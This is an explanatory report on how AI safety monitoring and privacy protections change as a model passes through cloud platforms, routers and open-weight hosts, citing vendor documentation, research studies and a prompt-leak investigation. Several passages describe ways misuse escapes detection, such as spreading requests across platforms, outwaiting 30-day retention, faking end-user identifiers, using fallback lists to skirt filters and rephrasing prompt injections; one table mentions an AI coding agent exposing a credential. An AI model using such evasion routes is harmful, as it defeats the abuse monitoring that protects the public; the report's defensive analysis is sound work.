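When Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June, AWS told customers they had to permit data sharing with Anthropic before using it. AWS had dropped that condition by autumn. It now states repeatedly in its documentation that it does not share customers' content with model developers, and that even the old sharing mode no longer does so.

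In late November, Google's documentation still included the June condition that customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 enable data sharing with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, "as required by Anthropic". But Anthropic's own guidance is that data from Google's platform stays in Google Cloud.

Google may have left an old sentence in place. It names only the June models, although the rest of the page covers all versions of Fable and Mythos. Both companies could also be right if Anthropic's tools examine the data without taking it out of Google's cloud. Google says "Model Providers" run automated tools on the logged data alongside Google's own. For its security programme, described earlier, Anthropic also instructs administrators to turn on data sharing for each model.

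The two clouds therefore differ on paper, but it is less certain that Anthropic's staff can read prompts from Google's customers. A hospital that needs to know should ask Google for a written answer and assume that sharing is on until it receives one.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced a compromise, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, in September 2026 and opened it to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23. The customer stores the prompts, Anthropic supplies the software that searches them, and the customer's staff investigate what it finds.

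Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out the general design, and press reports on the beta fill in some of the details. A request goes through the following steps:

1. The usual real-time filters check the request, and the model answers.
2. The system writes an encrypted record to storage in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys and access rules. The customer must keep it for 30 days.
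3. Anthropic's software searches the stored records for patterns, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or signs of a stolen key. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that the cloud service runs this software, in occasional 15-minute scans.
4. If the software finds a problem, it creates a *Safety Case*. This gives the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifying numbers of the conversations, but not their text.
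5. The customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the conversations.

This is zero data retention only for Anthropic, since the text is still stored for a month, though no longer by Anthropic. The customer also has less control over it than "storage" suggests. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the records are in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly. A security team that receives a conversation's number will probably have to find the text in its own logs. Exame adds that the records can contain the model's reasoning, which would be valuable to anyone trying to copy the model. That may be why Anthropic protects them, though the report gives no reason.

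On Anthropic's own platform, the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards beta covers requests through the Messages API, the company's main programming interface. It does not automatically cover uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. Customers can also use the beta on Bedrock and Google's platform, while support on Foundry is still to come. On Bedrock, Anthropic offers verified access for cybersecurity work only to customers with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

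Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. During the transition, eligible customers can use Fable without storage, and on Bedrock they can do so until December 31, 2026. Anthropic limits this exemption to a customer's "own internal business applications", so a chatbot for patients may well not qualify. The makers of some products built on Claude can extend the exemption to their own business customers if Anthropic agrees. Anthropic can withdraw the exemption, and its usage policy and real-time filters still apply to exempt customers.

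OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. Customers keep the text on infrastructure they control, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the software detects misuse, it tells OpenAI only the category and severity, which OpenAI can use to restrict the customer. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal and can choose to share the relevant text. In a difficult case, a hospital might have to give up some of its promised privacy to prove that it did nothing wrong. The one exception to zero data retention is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review and legal reporting.

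### What each company can detect

The customer is usually best placed to recognise a stolen key because it knows which projects it runs and when its staff work, so it can tell an attack from a busy week. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends warnings directly to the customer's security team, but as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, the customer then needs staff to review them. A large bank already has such staff. On Bedrock generally, AWS emails questions about suspected abuse to the address on the account and may suspend a customer who does not reply. If the clinic registered its account under the address of an employee who has since left, it might not learn of the theft until its chatbot stops working.

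A platform can compare the traffic it keeps across customers, but it has no traffic from competing platforms. Suppose the attacker with 40 requests uses Claude and sends ten through each of Bedrock, Foundry, Google and Anthropic's own service. AWS and Google would each have at most a quarter of the project. Anthropic could have half, because it also operates Claude on Foundry, but it would lack at least the ten requests on Bedrock. The developer is the natural party to combine the requests, but it is also the one that these arrangements most often prevent from seeing the text. If several customers' alerts arrived at about the same time, Anthropic might suspect a connection, but it could not confirm it without asking each customer for the conversations.

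The customer may also be the attacker, in which case Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would leave the attacker to investigate their own abuse. This probably matters little for the banks that helped design the system, where the attacker is more likely to be an employee whom the security team would want to catch. It would matter more if Anthropic opened the system to small or newly formed companies. Anthropic's separate alert gives it some protection, because a customer that repeatedly reported false alarms in the same category would stand out.

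Time limits on storage leave another gap, because an attacker who waits five weeks between steps could defeat any system that deletes everything after 30 days. Such a delay would hinder someone running hundreds of automated requests much more than a patient spy. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic argued for storing data for a "meaningful period" without showing that 30 days was the right length, and did not disclose in September how far back its automated analysis looks.

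### The privacy case against storage

Companies put information into prompts that they would not email to a supplier. Microsoft, which sells Fable to its own customers, reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 because of the 30-day storage requirement, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*. Microsoft understood the safety argument for storing prompts but still hesitated to leave its own data with Anthropic.

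Some organisations are also not free to let outsiders store or read their prompts. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged material, and a drug company's may contain safety reports that only trained staff are allowed to see. Customers told Anthropic that if another company held their data, they would have to notify all their own customers and change contracts. Many of these firms already monitor their employees, and their objection was to outsiders reading the prompts.

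Stored text can also leak, or a court can demand it. Anthropic's 30-day limit does not cover conversations that its systems have flagged or that the law requires it to keep, and these are likely to be among the most sensitive. Flagging also exposes innocent people, since false alarms can easily outnumber real misuse, as they did with the clinic's filters. A reviewer looking for people planning a poisoning would read many questions from worried patients. Those patients never agreed to AWS's or Anthropic's terms and have probably not heard of either company's storage rules.

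Anthropic has tried to limit the intrusion where it holds the data itself. By default, its staff cannot read stored conversations. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and each access goes into a log that they cannot alter. These sensible controls make casual snooping unlikely, but they do not help an organisation that is legally required to keep the text from all outsiders.

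Large customers can now meet that duty and still use the most capable models if they qualify for an exemption and have the staff to handle alerts. The clinic probably meets neither condition. On Bedrock it can use Fable and let AWS keep its patients' questions for up to 30 days, or use Opus 4.8 with nothing stored. Opus 4.8 is probably good enough to explain what a leaflet says about a missed tablet.

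## Model routers and hosts of open-weight models

The clinic can make that choice only if it knows which company will process its requests. If it buys from a router, that company may change from one request to the next. The router receives a request in a common format, chooses a host, translates the request into the host's format, forwards it and returns the response. A safety setting can get lost at any of these steps.

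### Receiving the request and choosing a host

A router can add stored text to an incoming request. OpenRouter lets customers keep *presets* in a shared workspace. Each preset combines a system prompt with a choice of model and host. If the clinic keeps its instructions in a preset, a staff member with permission to edit the workspace can alter what the chatbot tells patients without changing its code.

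The router then picks a host. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the default choice depends on the actual cost of an answer at each host, how fast the host is, how often it fails or turns requests away, and whether its tool calls are well formed. (A *tool call* is a model's instruction to another program, for example to send an email.) Hosts' content filters are not among the listed factors. Most requests go to a host picked at random from those that score best. Hosts that score badly still get a small share, so OpenRouter can notice if they improve.

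This makes it harder to test a product before launch. Suppose one host receives 2% of the requests for the clinic's model and runs no content filter. If the clinic tests 50 conversations, there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none of them reaches that host. Once the chatbot handles 1,000 conversations a week, about 20 a week will reach it. Follow-up questions normally go to the same host while it holds the earlier text in temporary memory, but a patient who returns later in the day may get a different host.

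Hosts also differ in how long they store prompts. In September 2026, Isshiki found that OpenRouter listed Amazon Bedrock as keeping no prompts, Anthropic as keeping them for 30 days, and Alibaba Cloud as keeping them with no stated time limit. He warned that customers who don't specify a host may send prompts to companies they never considered.

### Translating the request

By default, OpenRouter passes on only the options that the host supports. It prefers hosts that support certain options, such as tools and the format of the answer, but safety options are not among them. A customer can set `require_parameters` to use only hosts that support every option in the request, but this setting is off by default.

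Suppose the clinic's software requests a moderation score with each answer and hides any answer that scores high for self-harm. If the host doesn't offer moderation scores, it returns none, and software that treats a missing score as low will show every answer.

Settings can be lost even when the developer provides the compatibility layer. Anthropic has one that lets programmers try Claude with software written for OpenAI's interface. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer silently ignores most fields it doesn't support, including `user`, which identifies the end user. It also moves all system messages to the start of the conversation. If the clinic's software adds an instruction midway because the patient has just mentioned that she is pregnant, the instruction still has the authority of a system message, but it now appears before her remark. The field that OpenAI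 uses to report a refusal is always empty. With some models, changing the randomness settings may also remove Anthropic's watermark, a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-written.

Other companies chose different defaults. LiteLLM's software stops with an error when a model doesn't support an option, unless the programmer has told it to drop such options, according to the company's *Drop Unsupported Params*. LangWatch, which makes a similar gateway, drops unsupported minor tuning options and reports that it has done so, but it refuses requests that depend on an unsupported option. An error would inconvenience the programmer, but it would let the clinic find the problem before patients encounter it.

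### When the first choice fails

If a host is down or too busy, OpenRouter by default tries another host for the same model. Customers can also list other models to try, which is optional because it changes which model answers.

According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, any error, including a moderation flag, can send a request to the next model on the user's list. One of its code examples puts a Claude model first and MythoMax, a community-made open-weight model, second. A clinic might write such a list only to keep its chatbot running during outages. But if the first model's filter blocks a patient's question about a double dose, the router passes the question to a model that may have no filter.

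Adding a filter usually blocks more harmful requests, but adding a second filtered model to a router's fallback list lets more of them through. Suppose the first model's filter blocks 90% of harmful requests, the second's blocks 50%, and their errors are independent. If every request had to pass both filters, together they would block 95%. With a fallback list, the router tries the second model when the first returns an error, so a harmful request fails only if both filters block it. That happens 45% of the time (0.9 × 0.5), less often than with either filter alone. The calculation applies only to blocks that reach the router as errors. A refusal that the model writes as ordinary text presumably counts as a successful answer, so the router would return it without trying the second model.

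The clinic can prevent this by listing only models it has tested behind the same filter. It should also record the name of the model that answered, which OpenRouter returns with each response. Testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts fallback answers, since a tester could otherwise attribute one model's behaviour to another.

### Whose request it is

Suppose a router sends requests from 5,000 customers through a single account. Each customer sends 200 requests a day, for a total of one million, and the developer's classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. The developer normally sees about 1,000 flags a day. One customer then starts sending 40 harmful requests a day, and the classifier catches them all. The total rises to about 1,040, but it typically varies by about 32 by chance, so the developer could easily miss the change. If the developer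 could tell the customers apart, it would see about 40 flags a day from a customer who normally produces about one every five days.

| What the developer receives | Flags per day after the misuse begins | Smallest group it can block |
|---|---|---|
| The router's account only | 1,040, up from 1,000 | All 5,000 customers |
| An identifier for each customer | 40, up from 0.2 | One customer and all its end users |
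| An identifier for each end user | 40 from one person, if only one is responsible | One end user |

The last row matters to the clinic because the person misusing the model may be one of its patients. If the developer can trace the requests only to the clinic, it has to cut off every patient to stop the misuse.

OpenAI accepts an end user's identifier in the `safety_identifier` field, which replaced `user`, according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends sending a hash of the username or email address, which is a code computed from the original that doesn't reveal it. For visitors who haven't logged in, the deployer can send a session number. Anthropic's equivalent field is `metadata.user_id`. Anthropic's *Class* documentation asks for an opaque code without names or telephone numbers and says Anthropic may use it to detect abuse.

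According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, if an organisation sends requests without user identifiers and they repeatedly reach a high risk level on GPT-5 or later models, OpenAI returns an error and emails the organisation a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI stops the organisation's access. When people use a model through a router, the router is the organisation that receives the warning. If requests include an identifier for each user, OpenAI can first delay one user's answers while it runs more checks, and then block that identifier. It currently does this for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry.

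OpenAI can't yet unblock an individual identifier, so a patient it blocks by mistake stays blocked. The clinic could give her a new identifier, but OpenAI asks customers to stop blocked users from returning under new accounts, so the clinic would first have to be sure the block was a mistake.

OpenAI recommends identifiers but doesn't require them. It could ask for them when it reviews routers under its new approval rule, although it hasn't said it will.

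According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, the router sends a hashed identity to hosts that require one. By default this represents the customer's whole account, so those hosts can tell the clinic from other customers but not one patient from another. If the clinic adds a code for each patient, OpenRouter includes it in the hash. Customers can also register their end users with OpenRouter and later deactivate them, but deactivation doesn't block a person's requests, so the clinic has to block them in its own software. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar option for passing identifiers to providers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

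End-user identifiers only help if the sender is honest. A customer who wants to hide misuse can invent a new end user for every request, and the developer may be unable to tell. Identifiers also don't help much across routes, because two routers that compute hashes differently will give the same person two unrelated codes.

They can also go wrong by accident. In *AI Gateway*, a post on Vercel's community forum, a customer described an August 2026 test in which it gave Vercel its own OpenAI key so that requests would go through its own OpenAI account. Requests used the key when their identifier had up to 64 characters, OpenAI's limit, but silently stopped using it at 65. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, attaches a much longer identifier to every request, so the problem could arise without anyone choosing a long one. A company that has zero data retention or verified access through its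 own OpenAI account could lose it this way, and the only sign would be a field in the response.

### Controls that routers add

Routers offer their own settings, which can restore some of what the default routing gives away. The table covers OpenRouter's.

| Control | What it does | Who sets it | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed host | Sends requests only to named hosts | Customer | Off |
| Training filter | Excludes hosts that may store prompts and train on them | Customer, per account or request | Such hosts are allowed |
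| Zero data retention | Excludes hosts that routinely store prompts | Customer, per account, workspace or request | Off |
| Workspace rules | Limit spending, models and hosts; check prompts for attacks and personal data | Workspace administrator | Only the account's existing restrictions apply |
| Screening for child sexual abuse material | Checks all requests on the way through | OpenRouter | On for everyone, under a plan announced for October 27, 2026 |

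Some of these settings do less than their names suggest. If a customer lists hosts in order of preference, the router will still use other hosts when those are down, unless the customer also turns off fallbacks.

Zero data retention has a similar exception. OpenRouter has a category called Safety Retention for hosts that may store prompts, but only to prevent abuse. By default, customers who sign up online allow these hosts even with zero data retention on, while enterprise accounts exclude them. Since October 18, 2026, the category has included Google's models on Google's own platform, where Google may log suspicious prompts. The clinic probably signed up online, so it would have to select "ZDR only" to keep its promise to patients, and might lose access to some models.

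These filters also depend on OpenRouter's knowledge of each host's policy. When it can't establish a policy, it makes the safer assumption that the host stores prompts and trains on them. When a customer uses its own key and declares that its contract with the host includes zero data retention, OpenRouter doesn't check the declaration before accepting it. The setting doesn't cover most outside tools a model may use, such as web search, so a patient's question could still reach a search company.

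Vercel's router offers zero data retention free for individual requests but charges $0.10 per 1,000 requests to apply it to a whole team. At $100 per million requests, the price is unlikely to deter anyone who knows about the setting.

OpenRouter itself doesn't normally store prompts, but customers can let it use their prompts and answers in return for a 1% discount, as Isshiki notes. Under OpenRouter's terms, customers who opt in to prompt logging grant it a permanent licence that they can't revoke, and it may sell the text in anonymised form. A clinic that spends $500 a month would save only $5 a month by giving OpenRouter these rights over its patients' questions.

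According to *Guardrails* (Moberg, 2026), OpenRouter's workspace rules can only tighten the account's restrictions, so a team can't use them to escape a limit that head office has set. One rule checks prompts against more than 30 known patterns of *prompt injection*, which is text that tries to make a model obey an outsider's instructions. It can record a match, remove the suspicious words or block the request. This check is fast and predictable, but an attacker who phrases the instruction in a new way will probably get past it. Another rule can remove names, addresses and telephone numbers before the request leaves OpenRouter. This may be the most useful rule for the clinic, because it works whichever host receives the question.

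In October 2026, OpenRouter added Armor, a classifier for agents' tool calls. A check on prompts can miss a dangerous tool call, such as a command to delete a clinic's appointments, when nothing the patient typed was dangerous.

### What a host of open-weight models controls

The developer of a closed model such as Claude can still set conditions for each platform that sells it. With an open-weight model, the host decides whether there is a content filter, what it blocks, whether anyone stores or reviews prompts, and whether the model receives standing instructions. A deployer that runs the model on its own machines makes all these decisions itself.

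The host can also change the model. Many hosts compress it by storing each parameter with fewer bits. Google's Gemma 4 31B, for example, takes up roughly 62 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and half that at 8 bits. A compressed model is cheaper to run, but may not answer exactly as the original does. DeepInfra, one of the hosts on OpenRouter, sells an 8-bit version of Gemma 4 31B alongside a "turbo" version, and customers can tell the router which levels of compression to accept. Some hosts also sell versions with the refusals removed.

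OpenRouter has tried to steer customers away from poor hosts. It wrote about differences between hosts in October 2025 and turned on routing by quality for everyone in March 2026. But its current routing measures quality by whether tool calls are well formed, so a host could score well with a model that never refuses a request.

Deployers can add a filter themselves. OpenAI publishes gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that judges text against a policy the user writes. Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026*, an account of a child-safety hackathon, describes participants combining it with OpenAI's faster moderation service. The moderation service can check every message, while gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about the policy in more depth. A written policy could suit the clinic better than a cloud platform's fixed categories because it could allow questions about missed tablets and send questions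 about dangerous doses to the nurse.

When a host offers a safety filter, application developers may still have to connect it. UC San Diego runs a model service for its staff and students and offers a safety classifier, but the application has to call the classifier before it calls the main model. A department that copied only the call to the main model would have a working chatbot without the classifier. The university tells programmers to decide in advance what happens if the classifier returns nothing usable. It also notes that its public list of models doesn't show this safety route.

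In return, the deployer gets stability. If the clinic keeps its own copy of a model and its filter, no developer can suddenly change either one, and patients' questions never have to leave the building. However, no upstream provider is monitoring for misuse.

### What the licences ask of hosts

The developer's remaining influence over a host comes mostly from the licence, and licences vary widely. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek has used for several models, requires anyone who passes on a copy to include the copyright notice and the licence text, but it doesn't restrict how the model is used. A host that only answers requests doesn't pass on a copy, so it has almost no obligations under the licence.

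Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who offers a service containing the model to display the words "Built with Llama" and follow Meta's acceptable use policy. The policy forbids licensees to use the model for listed purposes or to allow others to do so. A host therefore has some responsibility for how its customers use the model, although the licence doesn't specify how closely the host must monitor them.

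Google's terms for the first three generations of Gemma come closest to the flow-down clauses in developers' commercial contracts. They treat a hosted service as a form of distribution and require the host to include Google's use restrictions as an enforceable term in its customer agreements.

None of these licences gives the developer access to the host's logs. Google or Meta would probably learn of a violation only from a complaint or a news report, and would then have to pursue a company that may be in another country. The developer can't shut off the model in the meantime, because the host has its own copy.

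### How marketplaces moderate the models they list

Most hosts and deployers get open-weight models from a *model marketplace*, a site where people upload models for others to download. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* by Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale (2024), the best-known study of how these sites decide what to allow, examines incidents at Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, a site for image models.

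Gorwa and Veale argue that models are unusually hard to moderate because they are both content and tools. A moderator can look at a photograph and decide whether it breaks the rules, but a model file is a very long list of numbers, and its user may produce something harmless or illegal with it. Moderators can test the model, but only on the prompts they think of, and they may not want to judge it by its worst possible use.

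The study describes four industry responses: licences, restrictions on access and use, automated moderation, and developing policies in public. All of them have limits. A licence depends on someone enforcing it. Automated tools can read a model's description and scan its sample images, but an uploader who wants to avoid attention can write a bland description. Restricting access works better for a model that moderators already know about, because the site can require people to identify themselves before downloading it.

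In 2022, Hugging Face restricted access to GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from an internet forum notorious for racist abuse. The site later disabled downloads altogether, but people who had already downloaded the model kept their copies.

Outside pressure has also changed hosting rules. In May 2025, Civitai banned content depicting real people after its payment processor pressed it to act. Child-safety groups have instead sought voluntary promises. Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025) covers companies that have committed to host models responsibly and to prevent their services from "scaling access to harmful tools".

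OpenRouter also calls itself a marketplace, but it sells models' answers rather than their files, which gives it more control. It can remove a model at any time, and its customers immediately lose access because they never had a copy. But a host with the file can keep selling the model directly or through another router, so removal stops only customers who don't look elsewhere.

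## Tests of whether a model behaves the same through different platforms

A customer who moves to another host or router usually keeps the same model name, but the model may not refuse the same requests or treat prompts the same way. Researchers have measured parts of this problem by comparing developers' chat websites with their programming interfaces, a downloaded model with its online version, and the same information placed in two different parts of a prompt. No large study appears to have asked one model the same set of safety questions on Bedrock, Foundry, Google's platform and a router.

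### One model through two interfaces

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, compared the Gemini and ChatGPT websites with the APIs that programmers use. They wrote 100 sensitive statements, 20 each on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality, and other topics such as violence and drugs. During one week of October 2025, a researcher in California put every statement to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the website and the API, producing 400 answers.

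Two authors then jointly judged which answer in each pair was more moderated, a term that can cover warnings and evasions as well as refusals. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 each made the same comparison separately. A classifier the team had trained earlier labelled the answers individually. The table shows the share of answers that each evaluator considered moderated.

| Evaluator | Gemini website | Gemini programming interface | ChatGPT website | ChatGPT programming interface |
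|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 57% | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 75% | 74% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 45% | 86% | 13% |
| Trained classifier | 78% | 89% | 86% | 26% |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently stricter than the programming interfaces, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the evaluator. For Gemini, their own classifier rated the programming interface stricter. The human judges rated Gemini's website stricter on six statements and its programming interface stricter on four. A split at least that uneven would happen about three times in four if there were no real difference. Claude rated ChatGPT's website stricter on 78 statements, but it agreed with the human judges on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs.

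The study's design also makes it hard to tell what caused the differences between the interfaces. The team collected one answer per statement from each interface, so some differences may be random. It put its opening instruction in the system prompt on the programming interface but in the user's message on the website, so both the interface and the placement of the instruction changed.

Answer length is firmer evidence that the interfaces differ. Gemini's answers were 34% longer through the programming interface, while ChatGPT's were 98% longer on the website. If the clinic's staff test questions about tablets on the ChatGPT website, they will learn little about how the same model will answer in their own software.

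An earlier study by the same group, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, includes a comparison closer to that between a developer's service and an independent host. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models, using 1,118 sensitive queries in 13 languages. DeepSeek's rate of "soft moderation", which includes partial and evasive answers, was 15.2% higher in relative terms when they ran the model locally than when they used the online interface. If the online rate were 20%, for example, the local rate would be about 23%.

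This is surprising, since an online service can add filters that a local copy lacks. The online service may refuse outright where the local copy evades, and complete refusals don't count as soft moderation. The result also depends on the classifier in the last row of the table, which labelled 89% of the answers from Gemini's programming interface as moderated, while human judges labelled 55%. The team reports accuracy above 95% in manual checks, but a gap as small as DeepSeek's could still come from the classifier.

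The same project found that Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated German political statements 74% more often when the requests came from India than when they came from Brazil. A router with servers in another country might therefore change a model's answers to the same prompt, although the researchers used virtual private networks and did not test routers.

### Where an instruction is placed

When a router moves the clinic's instructions into the patient's message, it changes the instructions' position as well as their authority. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested how position affects the use of personal information. They used a larger and a smaller model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and 50 descriptions of people, such as "Christian" or "socialist". They told the model who it was talking to, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and asked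 it for 200 words about each of the 50 groups.

A sentiment classifier then scored how negative each text was. For every group described, the researchers subtracted the lowest score it received across all audiences from the highest, and averaged the results:

Bias = (1/*n*) Σ*ⱼ* (max*ᵢ* *sᵢⱼ* − min*ᵢ* *sᵢⱼ*)

Here *sᵢⱼ* is the negative-sentiment score when the model describes group *j* to audience *i*. A high value means the model changes how it describes a group to suit the audience.

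The value was higher with the system prompt for five of the six models. The difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.127 for GPT-4o, but close to zero for GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt described the user as a socialist, Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo". When the user gave this information instead, Sonnet gave a neutral account of people who take ideas from both sides.

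Placing the description of the user in the system prompt rather than the user's message also affected the models' decisions. Neumann and colleagues asked the models to rank four cases in each of 40 scenarios about scarce resources. In one about organ transplants, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, C, B, D when the system prompt described the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. The two rankings differ in the order of one of the six pairs of patients, so Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement that equals 1 for identical rankings, is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

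However, the researchers changed the wording along with the position. The system prompt included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only stated the identity. That extra instruction could explain much of the effect. A router that moves the clinic's text word for word changes only its position, and the experiment doesn't show how much that matters. The clinic could find out by sending a few hundred questions about doses with its real instructions in each position.

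### Changes that interact

Before a model answers a request, a host may have compressed the model, a router may have moved the instructions, and a platform may have added instructions of its own. Neumann and Singh's example of a mental-health chatbot showed how such changes can combine badly. They also reviewed how auditors test language models and found that studies of one component, such as compression or a system prompt, mostly hold everything else constant.

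The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but a made-up example shows why it matters. Suppose 1% of a model's answers about doses are unsafe. Compressing the model raises this to 2%, and so does adding a long platform prompt to the original model. An auditor who tested each change separately would expect about 3% with both. But if the compressed model is worse at following long prompts, the real figure could be 8%, and only a test with both changes would reveal it.

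Testing every combination of settings soon becomes a lot of work. Five settings with two options each give 2⁵ = 32 versions, and 500 questions per version means 16,000 answers to check. The clinic can instead test the exact combination it plans to use, with the host fixed, and repeat the test whenever a supplier changes something. A bad result would be a reason not to launch, but it wouldn't show which company's change caused the problem.

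### Checking which model a host runs

Open-weight models allow a cleaner comparison because the customer can run the published weights and use the answers as a reference. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a statistical test for this purpose in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). It works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts and collect several answers to each from the reference model.
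2. Collect the same number from the host, with the same settings.
3. Measure how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets.
4. Combine the averages into one number: similarity within the reference set, plus similarity within the host's set, minus twice the similarity between them. If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero.
5. Mix all the answers, divide them at random into two new sets and calculate the number again. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times.
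6. If the real number is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the host's model behaves differently.

Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 between two reference answers, 0.62 between two of the host's answers, and 0.55 between a reference answer and a host answer. The result is 0.60 + 0.62 − (2 × 0.55) = 0.12. The shuffling shows whether chance alone would often produce a number that large.

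Gao and her co-authors tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Hosts and models have changed a great deal since then, so the proportion may be quite different now. A detectable difference could mean that a host has substituted a cheaper model, but compression, a watermark or an undisclosed system prompt could also cause it.

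General tests like this may miss a small change in refusals. A customer can count refusals directly, but may need many prompts. If the original model refuses 90% of a set of harmful requests and the host's version refuses 60%, sending about 30 requests to each will usually reveal the difference. If the host's version refuses 85%, the customer needs to send nearly 700 to each. Someone who tests 20 hosts that all serve the original model unchanged should expect about one false alarm at the usual 5% significance threshold.

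A customer can't run closed models such as Claude or GPT itself, so it has to compare the platform against the developer's service. If Claude answers differently through a cloud platform, the cause could be the platform's filter, a default setting or a different version of the model. The customer would probably need the developer's help to find out which.

These tests examine only the answers, so they can't show what happened to the prompts. If a host secretly forwards requests to the model's developer, the answers may match the reference perfectly.

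### Two million marked prompts

Between July and November 2026, a team at the industrial security company Dragos, led by chief research officer HD Moore, tested what happens to prompts. The team sent nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets and watched for anyone who tried to use the secrets, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. Dragos published its findings on November 19.

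The secrets included web addresses, passwords and working keys to empty AWS accounts. Moore put each one in a single request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, a summary of reporting by Ars Technica. If someone later used a key, Moore could tell which request it came from and what route that request had taken. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* reports that the prompts went through OpenRouter. Other accounts describe requests to AI services in general, so some may have taken another route.

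Dragos found signs that attackers had broken into at least three hosts. The attackers took hundreds of the AWS keys, tried some within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests to AWS. They searched for stored files and passwords, tried to create accounts to keep their access, and tried to turn on AI models in Bedrock. In at least one case, the host had rejected some of the stolen requests before the model ran. Moore inferred that the attackers were copying prompts at the point where the prompts entered the host's systems.

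Other prompts leaked without a break-in, because several resellers on a marketplace for model access could read and keep customers' prompts using the marketplace's ordinary logging tools. Moore traced the leaks by sending identical requests for the same model through different resellers and checking which secrets someone used.

Privacy settings often made no visible difference. Computers at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret web addresses contained in more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. They did so for about two-thirds of the requests marked for zero data retention or no data collection. Requests sent through American hosts that were reselling the laboratory's models had the same result.

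A visit to a link is weaker evidence than the use of a stolen key, because an automated system might open the link while it processes the request. A long delay before the visit makes that explanation less likely. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that someone opened links several days after the team had sent them with zero retention turned on. In another case, someone in China first opened a link 24 days after the request, and several other devices opened it later. Some company must have kept those links. Cybernews reports that one planted link ended up in a company's internal chat in China.

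The method can prove that a prompt leaked but not that a route is safe. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that Dragos mapped roughly 2,000 routes, hundreds of which included a system it couldn't identify. If the team had spread its prompts evenly, each route would have carried about 1,000 prompts. A thief who tried one secret in 500 would have an 86% chance of being caught, but one who tried one in 10,000 would have only about a 10% chance. Someone who collected prompts to train a model might never use a secret.

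The clinic's patients would be especially hard to protect this way. A question about a missed tablet contains no password, so this method would not detect its theft. The clinic could add marked questions of its own, but they would mostly catch thieves looking for keys rather than medical information.

### The removal of three hosts

OpenRouter removed three hosts and said nobody had broken into its own systems. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 *endpoints*, each of which is one host's version of a model. Some of these withdrawals were precautionary, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, so not all 125 endpoints had necessarily leaked prompts.

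The press disagrees about how firmly anyone has identified the three. ENTER.CO, which cites BleepingComputer and OpenRouter's statement, names them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine writes that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named the removed hosts, and that the disclosures those three companies published were not linked to the removals. Each company did describe an exposure of its own:

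| Host | What it reported | Period | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a GitHub credential, and an outsider downloaded stored samples of prompts | Prompts from June and July | MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that handled requests from OpenRouter | October 21–22, possibly until November 8 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 |
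| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests to MiniMax's own service | May 28 to November 11 | MiniMax models |

A check of the host's answers would probably have missed all three. Novita's mistake would have been the hardest to spot, because customers still received answers from a real MiniMax model. For more than five months, some of their prompts went to a different company from the one they had chosen. A fourth host, Atlas Cloud, voluntarily withdrew its models after an incident involving a third party, while it finished security tests.

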